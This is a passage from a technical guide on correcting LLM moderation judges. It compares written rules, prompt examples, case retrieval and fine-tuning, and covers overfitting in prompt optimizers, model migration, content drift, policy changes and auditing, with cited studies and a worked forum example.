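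The results differ mainly because the available improvements differed in size. A gain of 50 points passes any gate, and when there is nothing to gain, rejecting every edit is the best policy. On TREC, several moderate gains were available, but a strict test on 16 cases couldn't distinguish them from noise. A judge with a working prompt probably has few large gains left, so with a strict gate it should miss out on less improvement than the loops did on TREC. The gate still needs enough selection cases for a moderate improvement to pass.

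### Toxicity prompts that mostly changed strictness

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied a task much closer to moderation. Google's Gemma 3 12B had to decide whether online comments from the CivilComments dataset were toxic. The comments fell into eight groups according to the identity they mentioned, such as a religion or gender. They compared 36 prompts with the starting prompt, scoring each by its balanced accuracy in the group where it did worst. Automatic prompt optimizers had produced 25 of the 36, and the other 11 were one-line edits that only changed what the model should do when unsure.

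The best of the 36 prompts gained 1.9 points in the worst group. To see what gain chance alone would produce, Marchenko and Somov resampled the comments 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's measured gain so that none had a real advantage, and recorded the best result each time, which averaged 2.7 points. Picking the best of 36 prompts that were no better than the original would therefore usually have shown a larger gain than the actual search did.

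Of the 36 prompts, 31 significantly changed the lower of two rates, the share of toxic comments the model caught and the share of harmless ones it allowed. But no prompt significantly improved balanced accuracy over all comments, and five made it worse. The optimizers had mostly made the model stricter or more lenient, which reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

Some prompts did more than change the judge's strictness. On toxic comments in six languages, one GEPA prompt raised balanced accuracy in Amharic, the weakest language, by 6.1 points. It beat the best one-line edit by 5.1 points with almost the same rate of false alarms, so a change in strictness can't explain the gain. The lowest score among the six languages rose by only 2.4 points, because German replaced Amharic as the weakest language.

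Marchenko and Somov found four prompts with a significant gain in the group that had started out worst, two for Amharic and two for a task about whether one sentence contradicts another. They ran the same prompts on two other models, but the gains appeared only on the original model.

| Prompt that helped Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Two GEPA prompts, Amharic toxicity | Gains turned negative | Gains turned negative |
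| APE prompt, contradictions | Significant loss | Significant loss |
| GEPA prompt, contradictions | Significant loss | Gain vanished |

(APE is another prompt optimizer.) The winner's curse could explain a lucky gain shrinking towards zero, but not its becoming a significant loss. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the optimizers had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular errors. Patches chosen from one model's mistakes are likely to have the same weakness.

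### One tuned prompt, five judges

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised the prompt of an LLM judge. The judge rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian expressed a set of facts. The researchers labelled 540 texts and adjusted the prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro followed their guidelines and labels more closely. Once the prompt was final, they labelled another 108 texts and used them to test it with five judges. The table shows weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

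| Judge | 540 tuning cases | 108 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek, the model used for tuning, did much worse on the held-out cases than on the tuning cases, which Kochelka and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the 0.2 drop in kappa, since rerunning an unchanged prompt on the tuning cases moved DeepSeek's kappa by only 0.024. But there were only 108 held-out cases, and they may have been harder for DeepSeek. The comparison shows that DeepSeek's score on the tuning cases was a poor guide to its score on new ones, but not that tuning made it worse.

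The choice of judge affected the size of the study's main result. DeepSeek rated texts based on false facts 0.177 points lower than texts based on true ones, more than three times Kimi's difference of 0.049.

The code-quality judge that Wahi tuned, which also did much worse on other cases, had gone through six rounds of such revision.

### How edits break correct answers

Besides the problem of inflated scores, a revision that fixes some mistakes can cause others. In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions as a model repeatedly revised an AI agent's memory, the system that stores and retrieves facts from past conversations. In each round, the model looked at the questions the agent got wrong and changed the memory's settings, prompts or code. These systems are more complicated than a judge with a few examples, but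 in both, every question passes through the parts that an edit changes.

Fang and colleagues identified which stage of each system caused the most failures. In two of the loops, edits aimed at that stage fixed 34% to 40% of the wrong answers, compared with 8% to 13% for other edits. Both kinds of edit also broke about 4% to 6% of the correct answers. Most of this damage came from shared parts of the system. For 427 of the 499 broken answers, the edit had changed the information the agent retrieved. When that information stayed the same, answers usually broke no more often than on a rerun without an edit.

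As the loops continued, edits fixed fewer answers, while the number they broke fell less or not at all. In one loop, early edits fixed the answers to 8.7% of all questions and broke 1.8%, while later edits fixed 1.2% and broke 2.3%. In 16 of 18 combinations of method and benchmark, later edits broke at least as many answers as they fixed.

When a judge is already accurate, a patch can break an even smaller share of the right verdicts before it cancels its own gain. The judge in the running example gets 324 messages wrong and 9,676 right each day. A patch that fixes 30% of the mistakes corrects 97 verdicts, but breaking 1% of the right verdicts cancels that gain. Once only 100 mistakes remain, the same success rate fixes 30, and breaking 0.3% of the right verdicts is enough to cancel it. A loop can therefore stop improving even if every patch fixes the same share of mistakes and breaks the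 same share of right verdicts as the first.

Many of the recorded repairs weren't real. Between 50% and 96% of the accepted steps changed the score by less than the variation between repeated tests of the same version. Fang and colleagues took one loop, MemPro, and tested the versions before and after late edits three times each. Only 4 of 98 apparent repairs were wrong in all three tests before the edit and right in all three after it.

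They then changed MemPro so that it tested every version twice, told the model which failures recurred, and accepted an edit only if its stable repairs outnumbered the stable answers it broke. Before that decision, a separate session tried to narrow the edit, which reduced the number of stable answers broken per edit from 2.5 to 1.4. In a comparison with five runs each, the modified loop gained 4.8 points on held-out questions and the original gained 3.2, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main runs, the modified loop gained slightly less than the original, but its results varied far less from run to run.

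### From rewritten instructions to added examples

Adding an example could work better or worse than rewriting an instruction. A rewrite can change every sentence of the prompt, so a bad one can lower the score by 10 points or more. Adding one contrasting pair to a list of 20 examples leaves most of the prompt unchanged and probably does less damage. Its benefit is also smaller and harder to detect with a few dozen selection cases.

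An operator who adds every correction without testing it avoids the winner's curse, because they aren't choosing among prompts by score, but they also don't filter out harmful examples.

*In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection* (2023) provides a little evidence on choosing examples in rounds. Its method repeatedly picks new examples for each input, and more rounds did not always improve the results. Compared with the fifth round, the seventh had more examples repeated from earlier rounds and more that had already led to wrong answers. The researchers suspect that these errors carry over from round to round. Because the method starts again with each input, the results can't show what happens when mistakes accumulate in one permanent list.

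An operator who has saved every version of a judge's prompt can run the missing experiment afterwards by testing each version on the same few hundred labelled messages, none of them used in any revision round. The scores would show whether the later patches helped, as long as the same messages aren't used both to pick the best version and to report its score.

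## When to write a rule, retrieve examples or retrain instead

An operator who finds a group of similar mistakes can add some of them to a fixed list of examples in the prompt, write a rule into the prompt, retrieve the most similar past cases for each new message, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled cases. No published experiment appears to compare all four on one judge's mistakes. Most of the evidence in this section comes from ordinary text classification, and only Databricks' *MemAlign* describes a tool for correcting LLM judges.

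| Response | What it can express | What it can break | Labelled cases it needs | Running cost for 10,000 messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | Distinctions that are easier to show than to state | Any verdict near the threshold | A few dozen at most, plus a test set | $10 for 20 examples |
| Written rule | A distinction that fits in a sentence or two | Any message that the wording covers by accident | A handful to write it, plus a test set | $0.40 |
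| Retrieved cases | Many small exceptions | Messages that resemble a stored case but need the opposite verdict | Dozens to tens of thousands | $2.50 for five cases, plus a search for each message |
| Fine-tuning | Patterns that nobody can describe | Any verdict | About a hundred at the very least, often thousands | No extra prompt text, but the operator pays for training and often hosting |

The costs assume one dollar per million tokens, as before, with 50 tokens for an example and 40 for a rule. The figure of a few dozen examples applies to a judge with two verdicts. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which tested models on detecting illicit promotion, found that two-way classification gained little beyond 16 to 32 examples, while classification into several categories was still improving at 128 examples.

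### Rules and examples on eight tasks

Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Errors to Rules*, compared written rules with fixed examples directly. Their method, ERGO, starts from a one-sentence instruction and repeats four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classifies a batch of 20 labelled texts.
2. The model sees the texts it got wrong, with the right labels, and also the ones it got right.
3. It works out which labels it confused and why, writes rules to separate them, and rewrites the whole prompt.
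4. ERGO scores the new prompt on a selection set, usually of about 100 cases.

After up to ten batches, ERGO returns the prompt with the best score. Cui and colleagues explain that ERGO includes the correct answers because the model otherwise writes rules that are too broad and cause errors in cases the prompt already handled. An operator who asks a model for a rule based only on the day's mistakes should expect the same problem.

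The table compares ERGO's accuracy with that of a prompt holding 20 diverse examples, averaged over five runs.

| Task | 20 examples | ERGO |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech or not (Ethos) | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 91.3% | 93.2% |
| Requests to an assistant, 150 types (CLINC150) | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Questions, 6 types of answer (TREC) | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.2% | 92.8% |
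| Questions on Yahoo, 10 topics | 72.7% | 71.7% |
| Requests to an assistant, 60 types (MASSIVE) | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| Average | 85.6% | 85.6% |

ERGO did better where many errors came from one distinction. On hate speech, the model got nine of its first 20 texts wrong. It then wrote a rule that hate speech must both target people for their identity and dehumanize or threaten them, and accuracy rose from 68% to 86.8%. The rule covers profanity of every kind, while an example of a violent insult that isn't hate speech mostly helps with similar insults. DSPy, a program that searches over instructions and examples together, scored slightly higher on this task, at 88.4%. On newsgroup posts, where the errors were scattered over many overlapping topics, ERGO's rules relied on keywords that led to wrong labels, and it did 4 points worse.

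ERGO and the 20-example prompt tied on average, but the tie doesn't separate the effect of rules from that of examples. ERGO used up to 200 labelled cases and could also put examples in its prompts, while the other prompt wasn't optimized. When ERGO could rewrite only the examples, its average was 0.7 points higher than when it rewrote everything, though that could be chance, but on TREC its score was 5.5 points lower, so the written rules mattered there.

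### Correct answers that the rules cost

In TREC, a question about a company or an army belongs under "human beings", a convention nobody could guess from the label names. ERGO derived a rule for this from a single mistake, on a question about a Japanese electronics company. The rule fixed more than 25 test questions, but the gain was uneven.

| Type of answer | 20 examples | ERGO | Change in points |
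|---|---|---|---|
| Human beings | 89.9% | 95.4% | +5.5 |
| Description | 89.2% | 92.8% | +3.6 |
| Entities | 81.2% | 82.2% | +1.0 |
| Numeric values | 99.8% | 98.8% | −1.0 |
| Locations | 85.5% | 82.2% | −3.4 |
| Abbreviations | 91.1% | 86.7% | −4.4 |

The losses are broken cases, since the model got questions wrong with ERGO's prompts that it had got right with the examples. They don't show which rule caused them, and some may be noise. The two figures for abbreviations match 41 and 39 right answers out of 45, a difference of two questions. Still, an operator who looked only at the 0.7-point overall gain would have missed the drop on locations.

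Rules can also fail on cases in the category they were meant to fix. ERGO's rule for hate speech missed some gendered slurs, while a vaguer definition written by the prompt optimizer GEPA caught them. Cui and colleagues call rules "precise but brittle" and examples robust but implicit.

### Three conditions for a rule

Cui and colleagues give three conditions for a rule to be worth writing:

- **Discovery.** The errors reveal a distinction that keeps recurring.
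- **Structure.** The distinction fits into a reusable rule. Either one pair of labels causes most of the errors, as on TREC, or many rare confusions share a cause. On CLINC150, for example, the model kept confusing requests to change something with requests to check it.
- **Repairability.** Applying the rule raises accuracy with little damage elsewhere.

A rough measure of structure in the errors is the share that falls into the three most common confusions between labels. This share was 61% on TREC and 17% on newsgroup posts. It was always at least 98% on tasks with only two labels, so it's useless for a judge that only allows or blocks. The operator of such a judge has to group the mistakes by subject and reason instead.

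The conditions are more reliable for ruling out a written rule than for recommending one. On six further datasets, ERGO never came first. Cui and colleagues had expected this on three of them, where the top confusions made up a low share of the errors. Errors were concentrated in the other three, but ERGO still lost, in two cases apparently because the label names already conveyed the distinction. A mistake may recur because the cases are hard even when the policy is clear, and restating the policy won't help with those.

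It may also be possible to get a good rule without diagnosing errors. APE, a simpler method that has a model propose five instructions and keeps the best, averaged 3.4 points less than ERGO, but nearly all of that gap came from the hate speech task. Without it, APE averaged 84.9% and ERGO 85.2%. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, similarly found that writing prompts from random examples and keeping the best matched a reinforcement learning method to within half a point on classification, at about a third of the cost. Mistakes seem most informative when the labels follow a convention that the model wouldn't have assumed, such as a forum's unusual policy. They may be less informative for a forum with an ordinary ban on threats.

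### Storing guidelines and cases together

MemAlign gives a judge both rules and examples. When an expert corrects a verdict and explains why, a model extracts a general guideline from the explanation, such as to judge safety by intent and not only by wording. MemAlign stores these guidelines in a semantic memory and specific cases, particularly ones the judge got wrong, in an episodic memory. For each new input, the judge's prompt contains every guideline and, by default, the five most relevant cases. The heat message would appear in the prompt when somebody complains about the weather but not when somebody posts a recipe.

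Databricks compared MemAlign with three prompt optimizers in its own tests, mostly with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 50 training cases per dataset. On cases the judge had already received feedback on, MemAlign often scored above 90%, while the others often levelled off in the 70s and 80s. On unseen cases, MemAlign was better at judging whether answers were correct and about level with the others on the other four kinds of judgement.

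The result on seen cases is less impressive than it looks, because the judge can presumably retrieve the same case it is judging, along with the right answer. But retrieval does address what Databricks describes as one of the biggest risks of correcting a judge, "fixing one error only to break it again later". An old correction comes back whenever the same message does, however many others the operator has added since. The unseen cases are the better test of whether the judge learned anything general, and MemAlign mostly tied on those. The tests also left out the obvious alternative, a plain prompt with a fixed list of corrections.

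Removing either MemAlign's rules or its stored cases made the judge worse in a test on one criterion, which is some evidence for using both. MemAlign learned from up to 50 cases in about 40 seconds for $0.03, while the optimizers took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. But searching the stored cases can add 0.8 to 1 second to every verdict, which is a long wait if the judge has to approve an AI agent's commands. MLflow's documentation, *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, recommends feedback with both positive and negative labels, and explains how to read the guidelines and remove what the judge learned from outdated feedback.

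### Retrieval from a large library

A much larger test of retrieval comes from the social network Xiaohongshu. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted posts into four levels by their risk of stirring up hostility between men and women, with 40,000 labelled posts to learn from and 5,000 others for testing. Given only the policy, a Qwen model correctly classified 50% of the posts at each level on average. This rose to 65% with similar past cases in the prompt and 77% after fine-tuning.

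Their own system, CaseLaw, reached 84% without using an LLM to decide the verdict. It finds the 16 most similar cases in the library, and each one votes only if the new post meets that case's own similarity threshold. A case that depends on subtle cues can therefore affect only very similar posts. If no case is close enough, a person decides. The developers ran this test too, and few operators have 40,000 labelled cases from one narrow area of policy.

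*Case as Judge* warns that a library needs roughly equal numbers of cases with each label and few near-duplicates, or the most common label will win votes just because it has more cases. The same should apply when an LLM reads the retrieved cases. A one-sided library may explain the false alarms that similar examples caused on Bluesky.

Retrieval and rules can also be combined. *CHAIRO* (2026) describes retrieving moderated posts similar to a new one and having a model infer a rule from them. This might suit small groups of exceptions that don't each justify a permanent sentence in the policy, but the inferred rule can vary from message to message, which makes it harder to check.

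### Adding rules without losing the old ones

New rules, like new examples, need to pass a test before they are added to the list. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), an LLM wrote search patterns to find personal information in court decisions, then patched them after failures. RuleChef keeps a patch only if F1 on a separate set of labelled cases doesn't fall, or if precision rises. Because this set is used to choose patches, it is a selection set. The table shows F1 on new text for two kinds of information.

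| Method | Dates, codes and quantities | Names, places and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written in one go | 74.2 | 7.4 |
| Patched, every patch kept | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| Patched, with the condition | 83.5 | 44.4 |

Unfiltered patches improved the weak rules but damaged the good ones. Patches filtered by the condition improved both, though each result comes from a single run and scores varied by about 3 points between runs. RuleChef's rules are also code that either matches a piece of text or doesn't, whereas an LLM judge may apply a rule in its prompt to messages the rule wasn't meant to cover.

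RuleChef's condition is too weak for a moderation judge. The earlier batch of patches, which let through two thirds more harmful messages, would meet both parts of the condition because precision rose and F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.55. A better condition would set separate limits on increases in over-blocking and under-blocking.

How the operator updates the list also matters. Having a model rewrite the whole prompt after each round keeps it short, but a rewrite can remove so much that accuracy drops. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse and gives an example. An AI agent doing office tasks kept notes on what it had learned, and a model rewrote all of them after every task. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the agent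 had achieved with no notes.

It is one case study of an agent whose notes were far longer than most judges' prompts. But a short prompt can lose an exception in the same way, and nobody would notice until the old mistakes returned. *Agentic Context Engineering* recommends storing each lesson as a separate item with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed. A model proposes new items, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so an update can't silently erase the rest. A judge's operator can do this with numbered rules, each linked to the mistakes that prompted it.

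### When fine-tuning is worth it

Fine-tuning makes better use of many labels than prompt examples do. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 23 difficult reasoning tasks, using Google's Gemma 2 models. These are the average scores for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

| Method | 30 labelled cases | Usually 150 labelled cases |
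|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 62.6% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples | 72.3% | 81.8% |

The examples stopped helping, while fine-tuning kept improving. But on 11 more ordinary language tasks with 50 to 100 cases each, the first two methods tied at about 82.5%. The crossover point therefore depends on the task, and a judge whose base model already understands the policy may gain little from a few hundred labels. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) also cites work showing that fine-tuning on few examples is unstable.

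In the running example, the supply of harmful messages limits how soon the judge can be retrained. At 200 a day, collecting 5,000 would take 25 days even if reviewers found every one. Training only on the judge's mistakes would be faster, but the judge would learn their skew towards "allow".

A fine-tuned judge is also harder to correct. The operator can delete a bad example from a prompt, but removing its effect from a model's weights means restoring the previous model or training again. When a change in Xiaohongshu's policy altered the labels of 20% of the posts, the fine-tuned model's average recall fell from 77% to 66%, while CaseLaw's fell only from 84% to 83% after its cases were relabelled. Putting a new policy in a fine-tuned model's prompt may not be enough either. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta had fine-tuned on its own list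 of harms. It scored an F1 of 0.24 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from. OpenAI recommends models that read a written policy when harms are changing quickly or labels are scarce, and when an explained verdict matters more than speed.

### Twelve over-blocks about medicine

Suppose the forum's policy also forbids encouraging self-harm, and one day's confirmed mistakes include twelve wrongly blocked messages about medication doses. Most resemble "I forgot my blood pressure pill last night, should I take two today?" Twelve cases are far too few for fine-tuning, so the operator first tries examples. The operator adds three typical questions to the prompt with the verdict "allow" and pairs each with a message about medicine that the judge rightly blocked, such as "nobody would miss you, take the whole bottle". The six examples add about 300 tokens, or $3 a day,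 and fill six of the list's 20 places.

The operator then replaces the examples with a rule. The obvious wording is too broad and the second attempt is too narrow, so the rule takes three drafts. Each version of the prompt could cause new mistakes.

| Change to the prompt | Possible new over-block | Possible new under-block |
|---|---|---|
| Three pairs of examples | "My dog ate the whole bottle, what do I do?", which resembles a blocked example | A calm question about how much would be fatal, which resembles the allowed ones |
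| "Allow questions about medicine doses." | Few, if any | Any request for a fatal dose, if the writer phrases it as a question |
| "Allow questions about normal doses and block questions about dangerous ones." | The message about the dog | Encouragement to overdose that mentions only a normal dose |
| "Allow questions about using medicine safely, including after an accidental overdose. Block messages that encourage an overdose or ask how to cause one." | A nurse asking which combinations of drugs cause overdoses | Someone who pretends that a planned overdose was an accident |

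The last rule is probably the best starting point. All twelve mistakes involve the same distinction, which can be stated in two sentences, and the rule also covers medicines and situations that no example mentions. It costs less to run than the six examples, and a moderator can read it and check it against the policy. If the judge still blocks certain questions, such as those about pets, the operator can add one contrasting pair of examples for them.

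A random test set would reveal little of the damage. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 messages mention medicine and four of those break the policy. A random sample of 1,000 messages would probably contain none of the four. But the main danger of a lenient patch is that the judge stops blocking messages it now rightly blocks, and the operator can easily collect those. If the judge now catches 85% of the violations that mention medicine, a month of traffic provides about 100 of them. The operator can run each version of the prompt on these and on the month's harmless messages about medicine.

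Retrieval would show the judge medicine cases only when a message is about medicine, so it would probably affect decisions on the rest of the forum least. But if the library contained only the twelve wrongly blocked messages, the judge would see a request for a fatal dose alongside five examples marked "allow", so the library also has to include the rightly blocked messages.

### Choosing by the pattern of errors

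After removing label errors and cases with missing context, the operator can usually use the remaining mistakes to choose which fix to try first. The advice on rules and on scattered mistakes is based on results from Cui and colleagues, while the rest relies more on reasoning than on direct tests with judges.

| Pattern of errors | Try first | Move on if |
|---|---|---|
| One distinction explains the group, and someone can state it | A written rule, drafted from both mistakes and correct verdicts | The rule keeps needing exceptions |
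| The mistakes are alike, but every wording is too broad or too narrow | Two or three contrasting pairs in the fixed prompt | The list runs out of room |
| Many small groups of exceptions keep coming back | Retrieved cases from a library with both verdicts | The search is too slow, or similar cases mislead the judge |
| The judge is too strict, or too lenient, on every subject | A change to the threshold or the label balance | One subject still stands out |
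| Single mistakes share nothing | No patch, only a note in the log | Several of the same kind accumulate |
| Errors persist across a stable policy, and thousands of checked labels exist | Fine-tuning, with rules and examples as the baseline to beat | The policy starts changing faster than the operator can retrain |

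## Keeping a patched judge accurate as models, content and policy change

A list of examples that passed every test can become wrong within months, even if nobody edits it. The provider may replace the model behind the judge, people may post different things, or the forum may revise its policy. No published study appears to have followed a judge patched with its own mistakes through any of these changes, so the evidence in this section comes from trained classifiers, LLM judges with fixed instructions, and a moderation system that retrieved its examples.

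### A new model behind the judge

Operators often can't choose when to switch models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes moving commercial products between models, reports that forced replacements have come roughly every 12 months.

The operator picked the examples because the old model got those messages wrong. The new model may get them right without the examples and make other mistakes that the list doesn't cover. The old examples can also make the new model less accurate. Suppose the old model was too strict by 0.5 in log-odds, and ten extra "allow" examples corrected this by shifting it 0.05 each. With the same list, a new model that was never too strict would be 0.5 too lenient. It would block the veiled threat about the school 50% of the time instead of 62%.

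Active learning has the same weakness. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) had one text classifier choose the training cases it was least sure about, then trained a different classifier on them. They used a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM), and compared the chosen cases with random samples of the same size. The table shows the LSTM's accuracy after training on a fifth of the available cases, averaged over ten runs.

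| Who chose the training cases | Film reviews | Subjective or objective | TREC questions | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 67.2% | 86.7% | 71.5% | 68.0% |
| The SVM | 65.1% | 86.3% | 72.7% | 66.6% |
| The CNN | 65.8% | 85.8% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| The LSTM itself | 67.0% | 87.6% | 73.3% | 66.3% |

Across two sets of runs, the second with half as many cases, the LSTM did worse with cases chosen by another model than with random cases in 14 of 16 comparisons, though never by more than 2.1 points. The other two classifiers did better with another model's cases about as often as they did worse. In tagging names in text, another model's cases beat random ones in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. Cases chosen for one model can therefore help another, but not reliably.

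Results for prompt examples are also mixed. In *Learning to Select In-Context Demonstration Preferred by Large Language Model* (2025), examples chosen with a small model helped two other models, one of them much larger, though that method selected for helpful examples rather than one model's mistakes. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig gave successive models the same programming tasks, with and without two examples. The examples still helped the newer Qwen model but made GPT-4o slightly worse.

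In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested a setup closer to a judge in production, changing only the model and keeping the prompt fixed. The judge graded each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and its prompt contained no patches. The table shows how often it matched the human grade on two sets of queries, and how many cases each new model broke.

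| Change of model | Matches, 2019 queries | Matches, 2020 queries | Broken cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 58.8% → 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 51.2% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but accuracy couldn't have fallen so far unless the 28% is a share of all cases. If so, GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. With a different prompt, which made the judge answer a list of questions about each passage, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raised accuracy on both sets. An operator therefore has to test the new model with the prompt the judge uses.

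A written rule may survive a change of model better than an example, which only implies the rule. *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, which warns that the model follows explicit instructions more closely than its predecessors but infers implicit rules less strongly. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that prompts left unstated, almost twice the share for stated ones.

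Before switching, the operator can test the new model on held-out messages, both with the old list and with no examples. The operator can also run each example's message through the new model several times without the list. If the new model no longer makes a mistake, the pair that corrected it could be removed to make room for one of the new model's own mistakes. Starting again is tedious, but gains from prompts optimized on Gemma disappeared or reversed on other models.

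### New content, same judge

A judge's error rates are averages over the messages people post, so they can change when the mix of messages changes. Suppose 5% of harmless messages are violent jokes, and the judge wrongly blocks 30% of those jokes and about 1.6% of other harmless messages. Its overall over-blocking rate is then 3%, as in the running example. If a popular new game doubles the share of violent jokes to 10%, over-blocking rises to 4.4%, even though the judge treats each kind of message as before.

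A judge's error rate can also change when the task stays the same. Jiapeng Li tested this in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (September 2026) with 35 versions of an AI coding agent, differing mainly in the model they ran on. Each version had tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Three unchanged judges read the bug report and the proposed fix, then decided whether the fix worked. The software's own tests supplied the correct answer. The table shows how often each judge accepted a fix that had failed the tests.

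| Judge | Median over 35 versions | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% and 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% and 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% and 69.0% |

The judges were worst at catching the failures of stronger agents. On the same bugs, they accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the versions 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half. Eight versions of a second coding agent showed the same pattern, but they were tested on the same 250 bugs. Some of the accepted fixes may have worked, because another model's verdict differed from the test result for 23% of a sample of them. Its verdicts didn't differ more often for stronger agents, so errors in the tests probably don't explain the pattern.

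A rule that used to matter little can also start to affect verdicts when the content being judged habitually breaks it. Jiapeng Li had judges compare two customer-service agents on retail tasks. The official score put GPT-4o 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while one judge, GPT-6 Sol, put it 17.8 points above. The agents' instructions told them not to send a message and use a tool in the same turn, but breaking this rule didn't affect the official score. Claude broke it in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol cited it in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the operator cares about the rule.

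Old error rates are therefore a poor basis for correcting new counts. The usual correction estimates the true share of harmful messages as

$$\frac{\text{share blocked} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

In the running example, the judge blocks 4.64% of messages, and (4.64 − 3) / (85 − 3) correctly gives 2% as the share that are harmful. After the violent jokes double, the judge blocks about 6.03%. With the old error rates, the formula now gives 3.7%, or 370 harmful messages a day, although there are still only 200. When Jiapeng Li corrected each new coding agent's score with error rates from the previous version, the average error in comparing the two rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

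### When the policy changes

Suppose the forum decides to forbid threats against real people even when they are jokes, but an old example in the prompt labels "I'm going to kill my brother, he ate my lunch" as allowed. If the operator updates the policy text and forgets the example, the prompt contradicts itself. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) presents editing the policy text as a quick way to adapt a moderation system, but it also describes prompts that combine the text with examples, where editing the text alone isn't enough.

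When a judge's instructions and examples conflict, it is hard to predict which it will follow. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) wrote conversations that began with an instruction, such as to answer in a certain language, then inserted up to 50 replies in the model's name that did something else. Across 13 models, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%, with little relation to scores on standard capability tests. These were replies in a conversation rather than labelled examples, but some operators format a judge's examples as earlier turns of a chat.

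Lu and colleagues ran a test on Xiaohongshu in which a policy change altered the labels of 20% of the posts. One version of the judge kept retrieving examples with their old labels, and its average recall fell from 65% to 54%. A model with only the policy text fell from 50% to 46%, so the new policy was probably harder to apply even without outdated examples. Outdated examples were still better than none, presumably because 80% of the labels remained correct. An operator should therefore relabel or remove the affected examples instead of emptying the list.

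The labels in the regression suite and the held-out set also need to be revised. Otherwise, the judge's correct new verdicts will count as mistakes, and the operator may undo a good update. An operator who deletes an outdated example should also delete its partner to keep the labels balanced.

### A record for each example

To find the affected examples quickly, the operator has to know why each one is in the prompt. A record for one example might look like this. Only the message and verdict go in the prompt.

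| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Message and verdict | "this heat is going to kill me": allow | The example itself |
| Paired with | A threat that the judge rightly blocked | Remove or relabel both together |
| Date | 14 July 2026 | Find examples older than a policy change |
| Reason | Exaggeration about the weather, no person threatened | Check whether the verdict still makes sense |
| Policy clause | Threats, section 2, version 3 | List every example that a revision affects |
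| Model version | The exact version, wrong on five of five runs | Retest the mistake on a new model |

Lu and colleagues store the reason for each decision with the case so that people can check it later. A model can help fill in the policy clause behind a decision. Majumdar and colleagues, for example, asked their models to copy out the exact policy passages behind each verdict. Somebody still has to check those passages, since a model can quote a clause that had little to do with its decision.

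Searching the examples by policy clause will miss some conflicts, because a new clause on violent jokes, for example, may affect examples recorded under "threats". After a policy revision, a reviewer should also read the whole list, which takes a few minutes for 20 examples.

### Auditing blocked and allowed messages

Netflix uses an LLM judge to decide which short explanations of its recommendations members see. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly audit of about 300 explanations, including both ones the judge passed and ones it rejected. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority sets the correct label. The system raises an alert if the judge's score is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. This threshold allows for weeks when the explanations are hard to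 judge and people disagree too, but careless raters would also widen the margin and hide a real decline.

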